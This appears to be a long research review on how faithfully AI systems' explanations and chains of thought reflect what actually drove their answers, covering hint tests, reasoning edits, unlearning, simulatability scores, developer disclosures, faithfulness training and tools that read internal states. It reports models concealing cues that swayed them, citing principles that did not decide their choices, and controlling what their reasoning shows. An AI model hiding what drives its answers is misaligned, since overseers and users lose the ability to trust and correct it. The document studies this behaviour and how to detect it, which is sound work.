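*Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, shows that people respond in different ways to a robot that emphasises some explanations by raising its voice, swinging its arm and lighting up its eyes. Fukuchi and Yamada afterwards grouped the 51 players by how they had traded. The 16 who traded most like the AI earned the most, and 11 "contrarians", who at first tended to do the opposite of what the AI wanted, earned the least. Ten cautious players came second, although they followed the AI only loosely.

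Fukuchi and Yamada take the variety as a sign that players kept their freedom. But the AI's strategy was profitable, so players who traded like it were bound to do well, and the result can't show that steering is safe. Fukuchi and Yamada accept that the real test would be to make the AI less reliable and see whether people still avoid its mistakes. They also propose a stronger nudge for people who react slowly and a weaker one for contrarians, to avoid driving contrarians further the wrong way. That might raise profits, but it would make the steering harder to notice.

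Guidance differs from persuasion in that it should make users more likely to disagree with the AI when it is wrong. Lai and colleagues' filter did this on randomly drawn reviews, whereas X-Selector's objective rules it out, so any resistance has to come from the user. It also matters whether the system could openly state its aim. Nobody would mind hearing that it chose reasons to help people catch its mistakes, but users would probably mind hearing that it chose the ones most likely to make them agree.

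A lender could use the same formula to reduce complaints. Suppose a model of applicants predicts that 20% would appeal after reading about their debt and postcode, but only 5% after reading about their debt and a missed payment. The lender would send the second letter, which is true but leaves out the postcode, even if no one there had decided to hide it.

### What should the system aim for?

The outcome that a selector is told to maximise largely determines what people see. For our refused applicant, four possible aims would work like this:

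| Aim | The selector favours explanations after which she… | What the lender must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | accepts the refusal | Whether she appeals |
| Accuracy | disputes a wrong refusal but accepts a right one | Whether the refusal was wrong |
| Understanding | can predict how the lender would treat a changed application | Her answers to test questions |
| Satisfaction | gives the explanation a high rating | Her rating |

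Agreement and satisfaction are the easiest to measure, which is a good reason to worry about them. Accuracy was a practical aim in Quizbowl because the right answer was revealed within about a minute, but a lender never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. Measuring understanding requires testing people, which customers may not accept, though a lender could test a sample of volunteers.

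An explanation that serves one aim may not serve another. In Munduku and Negre's study, the order that people understood best had the lowest acceptance rate, though not significantly so. A selector that learned from acceptance would therefore not have favoured that order. Munduku and Negre also cite experiments by Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff in which personalised explanations made people more satisfied but less effective at making decisions. In Lai and colleagues' first study, people who had chosen the relevant words rated the AI as more useful but didn't judge the reviews any better.

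Accuracy seems the best aim when a user is deciding whether to take an AI's advice, and understanding seems best when she wants to know how an AI has treated her. But neither aim rewards faithfulness directly, as the trick highlights show. Adding a faithfulness score to the total wouldn't be enough, because a false explanation could still win by scoring well on everything else. It would be safer to test each candidate for faithfulness first and let the selector choose only among those that pass. The lender's letter about the missed payment would still pass, so an auditor would also need to know what the selector was set to maximise.

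## Measuring the explanations language models give of themselves (2023 to 2026)

X-Selector chose among explanations that other methods had already produced. A language model that explains its own answer writes the explanation and selects the reasons to include at the same time. This *self-explanation* should report what determined the answer, but it is only a few sentences long, so when it leaves out a reason, it is hard to tell whether it is false or just short.

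A model may give its reasons before or after the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, because the model takes in its own earlier text as it writes. Reasons given after the answer can't have affected it, though they may still be correct.

### Planting a cue

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test in 2023. The evaluator does the following:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
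2. Ask again, adding a cue that favours a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the answer in the cue.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions the cue.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates this with the question of whether 3! (the product of 1, 2 and 3) equals 3 or 6. Normally the model multiplies the numbers and answers 6. When the user suggests 3, the model writes "3! = 3" and answers 3, without mentioning the suggestion. The test is useful because the evaluator knows that the suggestion changed the answer.

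The early results were discouraging. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues found that such cues swayed models on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were probably not due to lack of space.

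Young tested 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download) with the same six kinds of hint, using 498 questions. The share of explanations that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

These percentages depend on how the explanations are judged and which part of the output is examined. Three automatic methods of judging the same 10,276 explanations gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for hints that appealed to an opinion, some of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that models recognise the influence and suppress it in what they tell the user. That may be right, but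 final answers are usually much shorter, and a keyword search can also count passages that mention the hint without acknowledging its influence.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), who introduced the FACE-Eval test, separate noticing a cue from acting on it. They gave 15 open-weight models opinion questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with signs of the user's views. They counted only reasoning that stated a decision to tailor the answer to those views. The signs appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool, such as a search of the user's email. Some were plain summaries, and others were raw messages from which the model had to infer the preference.

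Every model's reasoning was less likely to include a decision to follow the cue when the cue came through a tool instead of a user message, and when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Gema and colleagues also measured the share of all cases with a cue in which the answer followed the cue but the reasoning included no decision to do so. This share was higher with tools for every model, and telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 points. Yet the answers followed the cue in 43% to 58% of cases under all four conditions. Most hint tests put the cue in the user's message, so they probably overstate how often models that work with email and documents disclose a decision to follow a cue.

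*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) moves the cue into the model's own reasoning. It inserts a thought, such as a decision to leave Einstein out of the answer, with either a mild or an outrageous reason, and tests whether the model will disclose that reason. The paper reports that reasoning traces affect the models' answers but that the models don't disclose this influence.

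### Editing the reasoning

A hint test examines what a chain of thought mentions. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues asked instead whether the model relied on it. They changed the text and looked at the answer:

| Change to the chain of thought | If the model relies on the text, its answer should |
|---|---|
| Cut it off early | Change |
| Insert a mistake and let the model write the rest | Change |
| Reword the beginning and let the model write the rest | Stay the same |
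| Replace it all with dots | Change |

Unlike the other edits, rewording tests whether the exact words carry information that no human reader would see. This may be the case if the answer changes even though the meaning hasn't.

How much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied widely from task to task. Parcalabescu and Frank point out a weakness in the method. If the evaluator changes a line of reasoning to "1 × 2 × 3 = 8" and the model still answers 6, the model may be ignoring its reasoning, but it may also have spotted the mistake or already know the answer. In Lanham and colleagues' own experiments, the reasoning improved performance only slightly, so the models often didn't need it.

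Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, avoid part of this problem by keeping only cases where the reasoning clearly helped. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded its confidence. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. The model gemma-4-26B typically reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The remaining text often included phrases of doubt and rechecking that had almost no effect on the answer.

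They also altered numbers in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics. With 20% of the numbers wrong, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs when the errors came before the jump and in 95% when they came after it. The comparison is a little uneven, because only with the later errors did the model still have the intact first part to rely on. But cutting the text off at the jump also left the answer unchanged, so the doubts expressed after the jump seem mostly not to affect the answer.

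In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) draw a graph of which steps in a chain of thought support which others. They call the reasoning unfaithful to the extent that a step depends on earlier text outside its apparent support, and inefficient to the extent that the dependence goes into steps that never lead to the answer. Reasoning can therefore be faithful but make the reader work through unnecessary steps, or be efficient but rely on something the steps don't show. Neither fault was consistently related to whether the answer was right, so a correct answer is poor evidence that the displayed reasoning produced it.

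### Making a model unlearn a step

A model may have learned a fact in training, so deleting that fact from the text doesn't remove it from the model. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues therefore changed the model itself. For each sentence of a chain of thought, they adjusted the model's weights to make that sentence less likely, without damaging its other knowledge. They then asked the question again and told the model to answer directly. If the answer changed, they counted the sentence as a faithful account of something the model had used.

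Researchers using this method need to show that it hasn't simply broken the model. After the change, the four small models tested gave the same answers as before to about 95% or more of a set of other questions, and their scores on a general knowledge test moved by at most 0.3 points.

Unlearning a single sentence could change the answer for 22% to 71% of the chains of thought, depending on the model and the dataset. In 12 of 16 comparisons, more chains of thought were faithful by this test than by the test of inserting a mistake. For Llama-3-8B on one set of science questions, the figures were 40% with unlearning and 16% with an inserted mistake. But for Phi-3 on StrategyQA, they were 22% and 50%.

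If unlearning a step doesn't change the answer, the unlearning may have failed, the model may have had another way to reach the same answer, or the step may have played no part. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower limit. People's ratings of how well each step supported the answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning that step.

Unlike hint tests, the method can examine only what the chain of thought contains, so a model could still pass if it left out a decisive cue.

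### What an omission proves

Suppose a language model makes loan decisions exactly as in the table from the first section, and an applicant has average debt but everything else as before. She scores 0.43 and the model refuses her. Its explanation could go wrong in these ways:

| Explanation | Fault | If only the factor in question had been average |
|---|---|---|
| "Your missed payment and your postcode" | Leaves out a minor factor, her short job tenure | 0.46, still refused |
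| "Your missed payment" | Leaves out a decisive factor, her postcode | 0.53, approved |
| "You have too many bank accounts" | Cites something that played no part | 0.43, still refused |

Leaving out the job tenure is ordinary selection, while citing the bank accounts makes the explanation false. Leaving out the postcode is harder to classify because the omission adds nothing untrue but is still misleading, like Bob's answer to Alice in the first section.

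Like the postcode, a planted hint is decisive. The evaluator ensures this by keeping only the cases where the hint changed the answer. An explanation that doesn't mention the hint has therefore left out something decisive. The reasons it does give may still be true, since the test doesn't check them.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers have mistaken incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A model's computation spreads over a huge number of internal values, so any account of it in a few sentences has to leave most of it out. On three small models, the hint test marked at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. But the text often affected the answer even though it didn't mention the hint. Replacing those explanations with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. For one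 of the models, unlearning a step changed the answer at least half the time.

They also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They sampled 128 responses to each question and kept the n responses that followed the hint. If c of these mention it, the chance of finding at least one mention among k of them is

faithful@k = 1 − (ways to choose k from n − c) / (ways to choose k from n)

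If two of ten responses mention the hint, the chance of drawing at least one that mentions it is 0.20 with one draw and 0.78 with five. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 0.9 with 16 responses for gemma-3-4b but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. When the hints were hidden data labels or black squares next to the answer, more responses made little difference.

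Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign of incompleteness, and argue that luck would have produced similar curves for every kind of hint. This is the weakest part of their case, because luck can produce both curves if the model mentions some hints more often than others. A model that mentions the professor at random in 13% of its responses would reach 0.89 with 16 responses, and one that mentions the black squares at random in 0.1% would reach 0.02. The curves also depend on sampling many responses, while a user normally gets only one explanation.

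Their better evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can act. It can affect the answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. They measured each route by mixing questions and reasoning from runs with and without the hint:

- direct effect = P(question with hint, original reasoning) − P(question without hint, original reasoning)
- indirect effect = P(question without hint, reasoning written under the hint) − P(question without hint, original reasoning)

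Suppose the probability of the hinted answer is 0.10 with no hint, 0.30 if only the question contains the hint, and 0.35 if only the reasoning was written under the hint's influence. The hint's direct effect is then 0.20, and its indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 0.25. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

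So the reasons in the text were often real causes of the answer, not pure inventions, but the hint caused the model to write them. A student who reads a chemistry argument for answer C will think the chemistry led the model to C, when the model wrote that argument because of the professor's opinion. "Incomplete" is a fair description, but the explanation still misleads her about what made the difference to the answer.

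Two cautions apply to hint tests in either direction. Parcalabescu and Frank note that a model may not recognise the hint as a hint, in which case it can hardly be expected to report it. It is also difficult to judge what counts as a mention. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model as a judge, and it found only 31% of the explanations that mentioned the hint. Only 36% of the explanations it picked out actually mentioned it. Their results with the dots and the unlearning still held when they kept only explanations that contained none of the hint's words.

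### Consistent, but faithful?

Parcalabescu and Frank object more broadly to this kind of test. Hint tests and edits to the reasoning compare what a model writes in one situation with what it writes in another. In their view, that measures *self-consistency*, whether the model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness to the model's internal process. A model might in principle use one set of weights to answer and another to explain, and have learned to keep the two consistent. It would pass every test even though its explanations had no connection to how it reached its answers.

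Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure, CC-SHAP, that gets slightly closer to the model's internal workings. It computes Shapley values for each word of the input twice, once for the word's effect on the answer and once for its effect on the explanation, and measures how similar the two sets of scores are. If "professor" strongly affects the answer but barely affects the explanation, the similarity falls. They are careful to call this a measure of self-consistency too.

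Their objection weakens the evidence from passing a test more than the evidence from failing one. They accept that consistency is necessary for faithfulness, so an explanation that contradicts the model's behaviour is unfaithful whatever happens inside the model. If a model writes that the professor's opinion made no difference, but removing the opinion changes the answer, a researcher can reject the explanation without examining the model's weights. Outside tests can check claims about which parts of the input mattered, because these are claims about behaviour, but they are not enough to check claims about the steps between input and answer.

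Examining a model's internals has its own difficulties. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used a tool that breaks a model's internal values into features that often match recognisable concepts. In five models, they compared the concepts active when the model answered directly with those active when it answered after a chain of thought. The two sets overlapped considerably. They then removed the shared concepts and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Above-average overlap made an above-average fall only 8% more likely, so finding the same concept in both sets is weak evidence that it drives the answer. Some concepts that drove the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

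### Predicting the next answer

Hint tests are also limited to cases where a hint changes the model's answer. This happens less often with newer models, so evaluators have fewer cases to examine. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead used simulatability, which Hase and Bansal had tested with students. If an explanation correctly identifies what influenced a decision, it should help an observer predict the model's other decisions.

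They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with other language models as the observers:

1. The model under test gets a case, such as a patient's record, and gives an answer (heart disease or not) and an explanation.
2. The evaluator picks a second case from the same data that differs in at most two features, such as the patient's age.
3. Five observer models predict the answer to the second case. They see the first case and its answer, but not the explanation.
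4. They predict again with the explanation.
5. The model under test answers the second case, which shows who was right.

The second case in each pair came from real records, because artificial edits can produce patients who make no medical sense. The 7,000 pairs comprised 1,000 from each of seven datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing, and moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

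The score is the *normalised simulatability gain*:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose observers get 70% of their predictions right without explanations and 79% with them. They gain 9 of a possible 30 points, so the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, equivalent to correcting three in ten mistakes. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative score would mean the explanations made predictions worse. Because the gain is divided by the room for improvement, small changes in accuracy move the score more when observers already do well. The same 9-point gain from 90% would give 0.90.

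All 18 models had positive scores, from 11.0% to 36.5%. The explanations raised plain accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Scores rose steadily with model size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the commercial models. They also varied by subject, from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Some of the shortfall from 100% is unavoidable, because a model that answers the same question inconsistently can't be fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues checked two models and found that this inconsistency limited their possible scores to 77.8% and 91.0%, while their actual scores were about 35%.

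Depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. The smallest Qwen model had the highest rate, 15.1%, and Gemini 3 Flash the lowest of those listed, 5.8%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on into four men and swerving into four women. It drove on, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The explanation left out the sex of the people, which was a decisive factor, and cited a principle that evidently had not determined the choice.

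Such cases were not typical. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two people compared differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the explanations were misleading mostly because the models had trouble describing how they weighed the important features, not because the explanations hid a social bias.

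### Does better prediction mean a faithful explanation?

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, whoever wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. They used the three best models in each family:

| Family | Score with the model's own explanations | Score with an outsider's | Outsider's as a share of own |
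|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and the differences were statistically reliable. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Part of the advantage could come from a model's access to its own chain of thought, but the Gemma 3 models had an advantage without writing one.

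The last column shows that around nine tenths of the benefit didn't depend on the explanation coming from the model it was about. An outsider's explanation that chest pain during exercise suggests heart disease helps observers predict most models, because most models have learned the same medicine. The models' explanations may still be faithful, since a reason can be both obvious and true of the model. But a score of 35% mostly measures how often the obvious reasons are the real ones, and only the last few points reflect anything that a model's own explanation adds.

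A good score can also hide a serious omission. Suppose observers correctly predict 70% of a lender's decisions without explanations and 79% with explanations that never mention postcodes, and that mentioning postcodes would let them predict another 3%. The full explanations would score 0.40, and the ones without postcodes would still score a respectable 0.30, but an auditor looking for discrimination cares about the missing 3%. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that the score is an average and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

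A true explanation can also get a low score. "Your short job tenure lowered your score" is true of the original applicant but would hardly help anyone predict other decisions. The explanation would score low because of poor selection, but the number alone can't show whether selection or faithfulness is at fault. That may be acceptable to someone deciding how far to trust a model's explanations in general, because useless and false explanations both leave her unable to predict what the model will do. The difference matters a lot to someone trying to repair the explanations.

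Predictive value is therefore good evidence that explanations contain correct information about how a model treats similar cases. It doesn't show the order of the model's steps, and every case in the main study was a question with two possible answers.

### How far the tests agree

Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, and the results differed from test to test. Zaman and Srivastava found the same with tests that used hints, replaced the model's reasoning with dots, or made the model unlearn a reasoning step. Their tests also ranked models differently. Gemma-3-4b scored better than the Llama models on the dots test and worse on the unlearning test.

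The disagreement seems more likely to come from the interventions than from the scoring method. The interventions test different things: whether the text mentions a cause, whether the answer depends on the text, and whether the model relies on the facts in it. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compares three ways of scoring the same intervention and reports correlations of at least 0.67 between them.

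In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to score better on a faithfulness test that uses one kind of edit to the reasoning. Scores on a test using another kind of edit also improved in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other. If the tests were unrelated, this would happen in about half of the comparisons. The tests therefore have something in common, but a "faithfulness score" means very little unless the test is named.

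### What developers disclose

Mayne and colleagues note that Anthropic wrote in its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no workable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. Anthropic now gives scores for "unfaithful thinking" as part of an automated audit, and these show that the problem persists, though its more powerful models do better. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations, and that the model was substantially better able to control what its reasoning shows. Google DeepMind doesn't regularly include faithfulness tests in its safety reports, although its researchers have published on the subject.

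None of the three has reported results from a full set of tests. Davies and Bearman want a set that covers hints, edits and rewording, with results from before and after the final stages of training. They leave the choice of particular tests to developers, so that better tests can replace old ones and companies find it harder to train models for a known test. But because the tests disagree so much, a company can choose one that makes its model look good, like the lender who chooses a rule after seeing the results.

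Outsiders can't easily check without the raw chains of thought. Developers have reasons to withhold these, since competitors could train models on them and they sometimes contain dangerous information. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access only to approved evaluators. The evaluation group METR has already examined raw reasoning from several companies under agreed terms.

Even full access would cover only the reasoning a model writes down. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra can complete a much wider range of tasks than before without any chain of thought. In those cases, evaluators have no reasoning text to cut, reword or corrupt. A user can still ask for an explanation afterwards, and evaluators can still plant hints or measure how well the explanation predicts the model's other answers.

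## Making language models' explanations more faithful (2023 to 2026)

Developers whose model does badly on these tests can make its answers depend more on the reasoning it writes, or train it to write truer explanations. They can also stop relying on the model's own explanations and instead translate its internal calculations into words.

### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

A model can ignore its reasoning, or let a hint influence every step, because the original question stays in its input throughout. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) tested two ways of reducing this:

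- In *chain-of-thought decomposition*, the model splits the question into smaller ones and answers them in turn, all in one text.
- In *factored decomposition*, it answers each small question in a separate conversation that doesn't contain the original question, then combines the answers.

Suppose a bank asks a model whether to approve a loan and adds that the branch manager is against it. With factored decomposition, the model answers a subquestion, such as whether the applicant's debts are high, in a separate conversation that doesn't mention the manager. But the model still sees the remark when it chooses the subquestions, so it could choose ones that lead towards a refusal.

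Factored decomposition produced the most faithful reasoning and the least accurate answers. Chain-of-thought decomposition fell between factored decomposition and ordinary chains of thought on both measures. The experiments covered four question-answering tasks and only one model. Leaving the original question out of a conversation may well cause both the gain in faithfulness and the loss of accuracy, since it also removes context that might help.

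Later researchers tried to train models so that their answers depend on their reasoning. Sun and colleagues describe FRODO (2024), which trains a model to prefer correct reasoning to altered versions of it, and FRIT (2025), which favours reasoning in which editing the steps changes the answer.

But an answer can depend completely on written reasoning that omits the decisive factor, such as the professor's opinion in Zaman and Srivastava's experiments. Making the answer depend more on that reasoning wouldn't have made the model mention the professor.

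### Rewarding explanations that help an observer

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to disclose such factors. They rewarded reasoning that let a second model, the observer, predict what the first would answer in a different case:

1. Make pairs of questions. In one version of the method, the first question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the second is the same question without it. In the other version, a language model writes a related second question, for example by asking for the least instead of the most.
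2. Run the model on both questions.
3. Give the observer the first question with the model's reasoning and answer, and have it predict the answer to the second. If it is right, count the reasoning as faithful.
4. If it is wrong, have the model rewrite its own reasoning, for example to state that the cue influenced it. Allow up to ten attempts.
5. Train the model to make the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely. Then repeat from step 2, for up to six rounds.

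Apart from a small constant that keeps the second logarithm finite, step 5 minimises

−R × log p(good reasoning and answer) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(bad reasoning and answer))

Here p is the probability that the model writes that text. R is a weight that depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the observer, compared with a prediction made without the reasoning.

This formula does not reward correct answers or resistance to the cue. The model can keep deferring to professors without penalty as long as its reasoning discloses that it does so. It also loses reward if its reasoning cites a cue that made no difference, because the observer will then wrongly expect the answer to change.

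In one test question, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and the user adds that the answer is probably no. The model gpt-oss-120b answered no with that remark and yes without it. In the example Hase and Potts give, the model's reasoning before training mentioned the user's opinion without admitting that it mattered, although they write that the reasoning did not mention it. After training, the model wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would otherwise answer yes, but "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

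To penalise both omissions and false confessions, Hase and Potts used the score

√(recall × (1 − false alarm rate))

Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the observer identifies. If a model's explanations always cited the cue, its recall and false alarm rate would both be 1, and its score would be 0. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised recall from 12% to 87% and kept false alarms below 3%. Across four sets of questions, the score rose by 31 to 48 points.

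Asking a model for faithful explanations worked much less well than training it to give them. Hase and Potts tried several instructions on a large Qwen model, including one that described the test, and the trained model still scored 25 points higher than the model did with the best instruction. The explanations also didn't need to be longer. gpt-oss-120b's reasoning averaged 137 words before training and 133 after. When Hase and Potts left out the rewriting and used only reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts, the average grew to 187 words and the model took about five times as long to reach a similar score.

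The method raised accuracy by only about 2 points on the related questions written by a language model, and on two of the four datasets the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict even without its reasoning. Training with cues didn't help on these questions, and training on these questions didn't help with cues. The Qwen model's score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, such as a note marking it as incorrect.

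These results look more like a habit of reporting persuasive cues than a general ability to report what determines an answer. The habit is still useful, because it carried over to cues that Hase and Potts had held back from training. However, the reward confirms only part of what the model writes. In the doughnut case, it confirms that the user's opinion was decisive, but not that the model first reached "yes" and then gave way, as its reasoning describes.

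Training for faithfulness also trains selection, because the choice of pairs determines which factors the model learns to mention. If a lender trained its model on pairs of applications that differed only in debt or payment record, the model would become better at disclosing those two factors, but nothing in the training would reward it for mentioning the postcode.

G-TEx (2025), a method included in Sun's thesis, starts from highlights instead of an observer's predictions. It feeds the highlighted parts of the input into the process that generates the explanation, so that the explanation draws on evidence about what influenced the prediction. The method depends on the quality of the highlights, and earlier tests found many highlights unreliable. The explanation can also be wrong when the highlights are perfect. If a lender's system highlights "debt" and "income" because both affected an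 applicant's score, a model could easily write that both counted against her, although her income helped.

### Putting internal states into words

A *natural language autoencoder* describes a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

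Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation actually encodes, so researchers can't directly check whether a description is accurate. They check instead whether somebody could rebuild the activation from it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, set out the steps:

1. A copy of the model, the *verbalizer*, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go. It writes a description of four or five short fragments.
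2. A second copy, the *reconstructor*, reads the description and produces a new list of numbers. This copy stops at the layer that the activation came from.
3. Training rewards the two copies for making the new list as close as possible to the original.

The usual score is

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the average activation)

A reconstruction scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it is no better than the average activation. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

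This objective doesn't require the verbalizer to write readable English, so the researchers first trained it on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation. They then penalised it for drifting from the style of those summaries.

The descriptions have led to discoveries. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt indicated this. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which somebody had translated the questions but not the answers.

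Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction shows only that a description identifies a state. Suppose the verbalizer writes that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation. If somebody replaced the second with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the change in score would depend only on how much the new words shifted the reconstruction, not on whether they were true.

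One of Anthropic's own experiments supports them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed single claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims hurt it more than removing false ones, but removing false claims related to the text hurt it more than removing unrelated false ones, so the related false claims were helping the reconstruction. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training. The trends were noisy, and none of the removed claims concerned the model's own processing, which is what people most want to know about.

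The argument seems right about what the score can establish, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are usually false. The faulty training data is a good reason to keep using the descriptions as leads.

### What could prove a description wrong

Researchers can test a description of a model's internal state by changing that state and checking whether the model behaves as the description predicts. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their analysis suggested that the model represented Texas as an intermediate step before answering "Austin". When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had still answered "Austin", that would have been evidence against their explanation.

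Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions in a similar way. When Claude was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description showed a plan to end on "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed an internal state from each version, and added the difference between the two to Claude's actual internal state. Claude then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time.

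Even a successful intervention can be consistent with several descriptions of a model's internal state. In another test, the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description "even numbers are rewarded", and the model's choices changed. They took this as evidence that the description had revealed a belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the change may have acted like an instruction in the prompt. If so, the state affects the choice but isn't necessarily a belief.

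A good test must therefore use cases where rival descriptions predict different results. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that signs of the model believing it was being tested weakened when they made the prompts more realistic. But a state that only registered artificial-looking prompts would weaken too. A sharper test might compare a natural-looking conversation that plainly reveals it is a test with an artificial-looking one from a real user.

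Suppose our loan model's state is described as "counting her postcode against her". If researchers cancel that state, the applicant's score should rise from 0.18 to 0.28. If the score stays at 0.18, the description is wrong, however well the activation can be reconstructed from it.

Tests like this take a lot of work for each prompt. Šekrst and Geld also point out that the tests are hardest to run where people most need them. Researchers can check a description of a model's hidden goal if they built the model to have that goal, but for an ordinary model they have no known answer to compare it with.

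### Comparing the written reasoning with the internal states

Internal states can also help to judge the reasoning a model writes. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, introduced a detector called VERITAS. It relies on a "Jacobian lens", which estimates how the state at any layer affects the words the model will write later. The detector works like this:

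1. Collect pairs of chains of thought for the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful.
2. At each layer and each stage of the reasoning, calculate the average difference between their internal states.
3. Use the lens to find the words that best match each difference.
4. For a new chain of thought, measure how strongly its states match those words, where, and how the match changes. A simple classifier turns the measurements into a verdict.

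The words fall into rough groups. In the faithful chains, the internal states stayed close to words about the question's context, and words about checking became more prominent later. In the unfaithful chains, the context words faded early, and words about explaining and reporting replaced them.

With one Qwen model, VERITAS averaged 0.749 accuracy over five datasets, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. A language model that judged the written text averaged 0.575, and the best of the other methods averaged 0.655. Internal states clearly contain information that the text doesn't, but VERITAS would still be wrong about a quarter of the time. It also learns which chains are faithful from labels supplied by people or tests, so it will learn any mistakes in those labels. It can flag an explanation as unfaithful, but it doesn't supply the true one.

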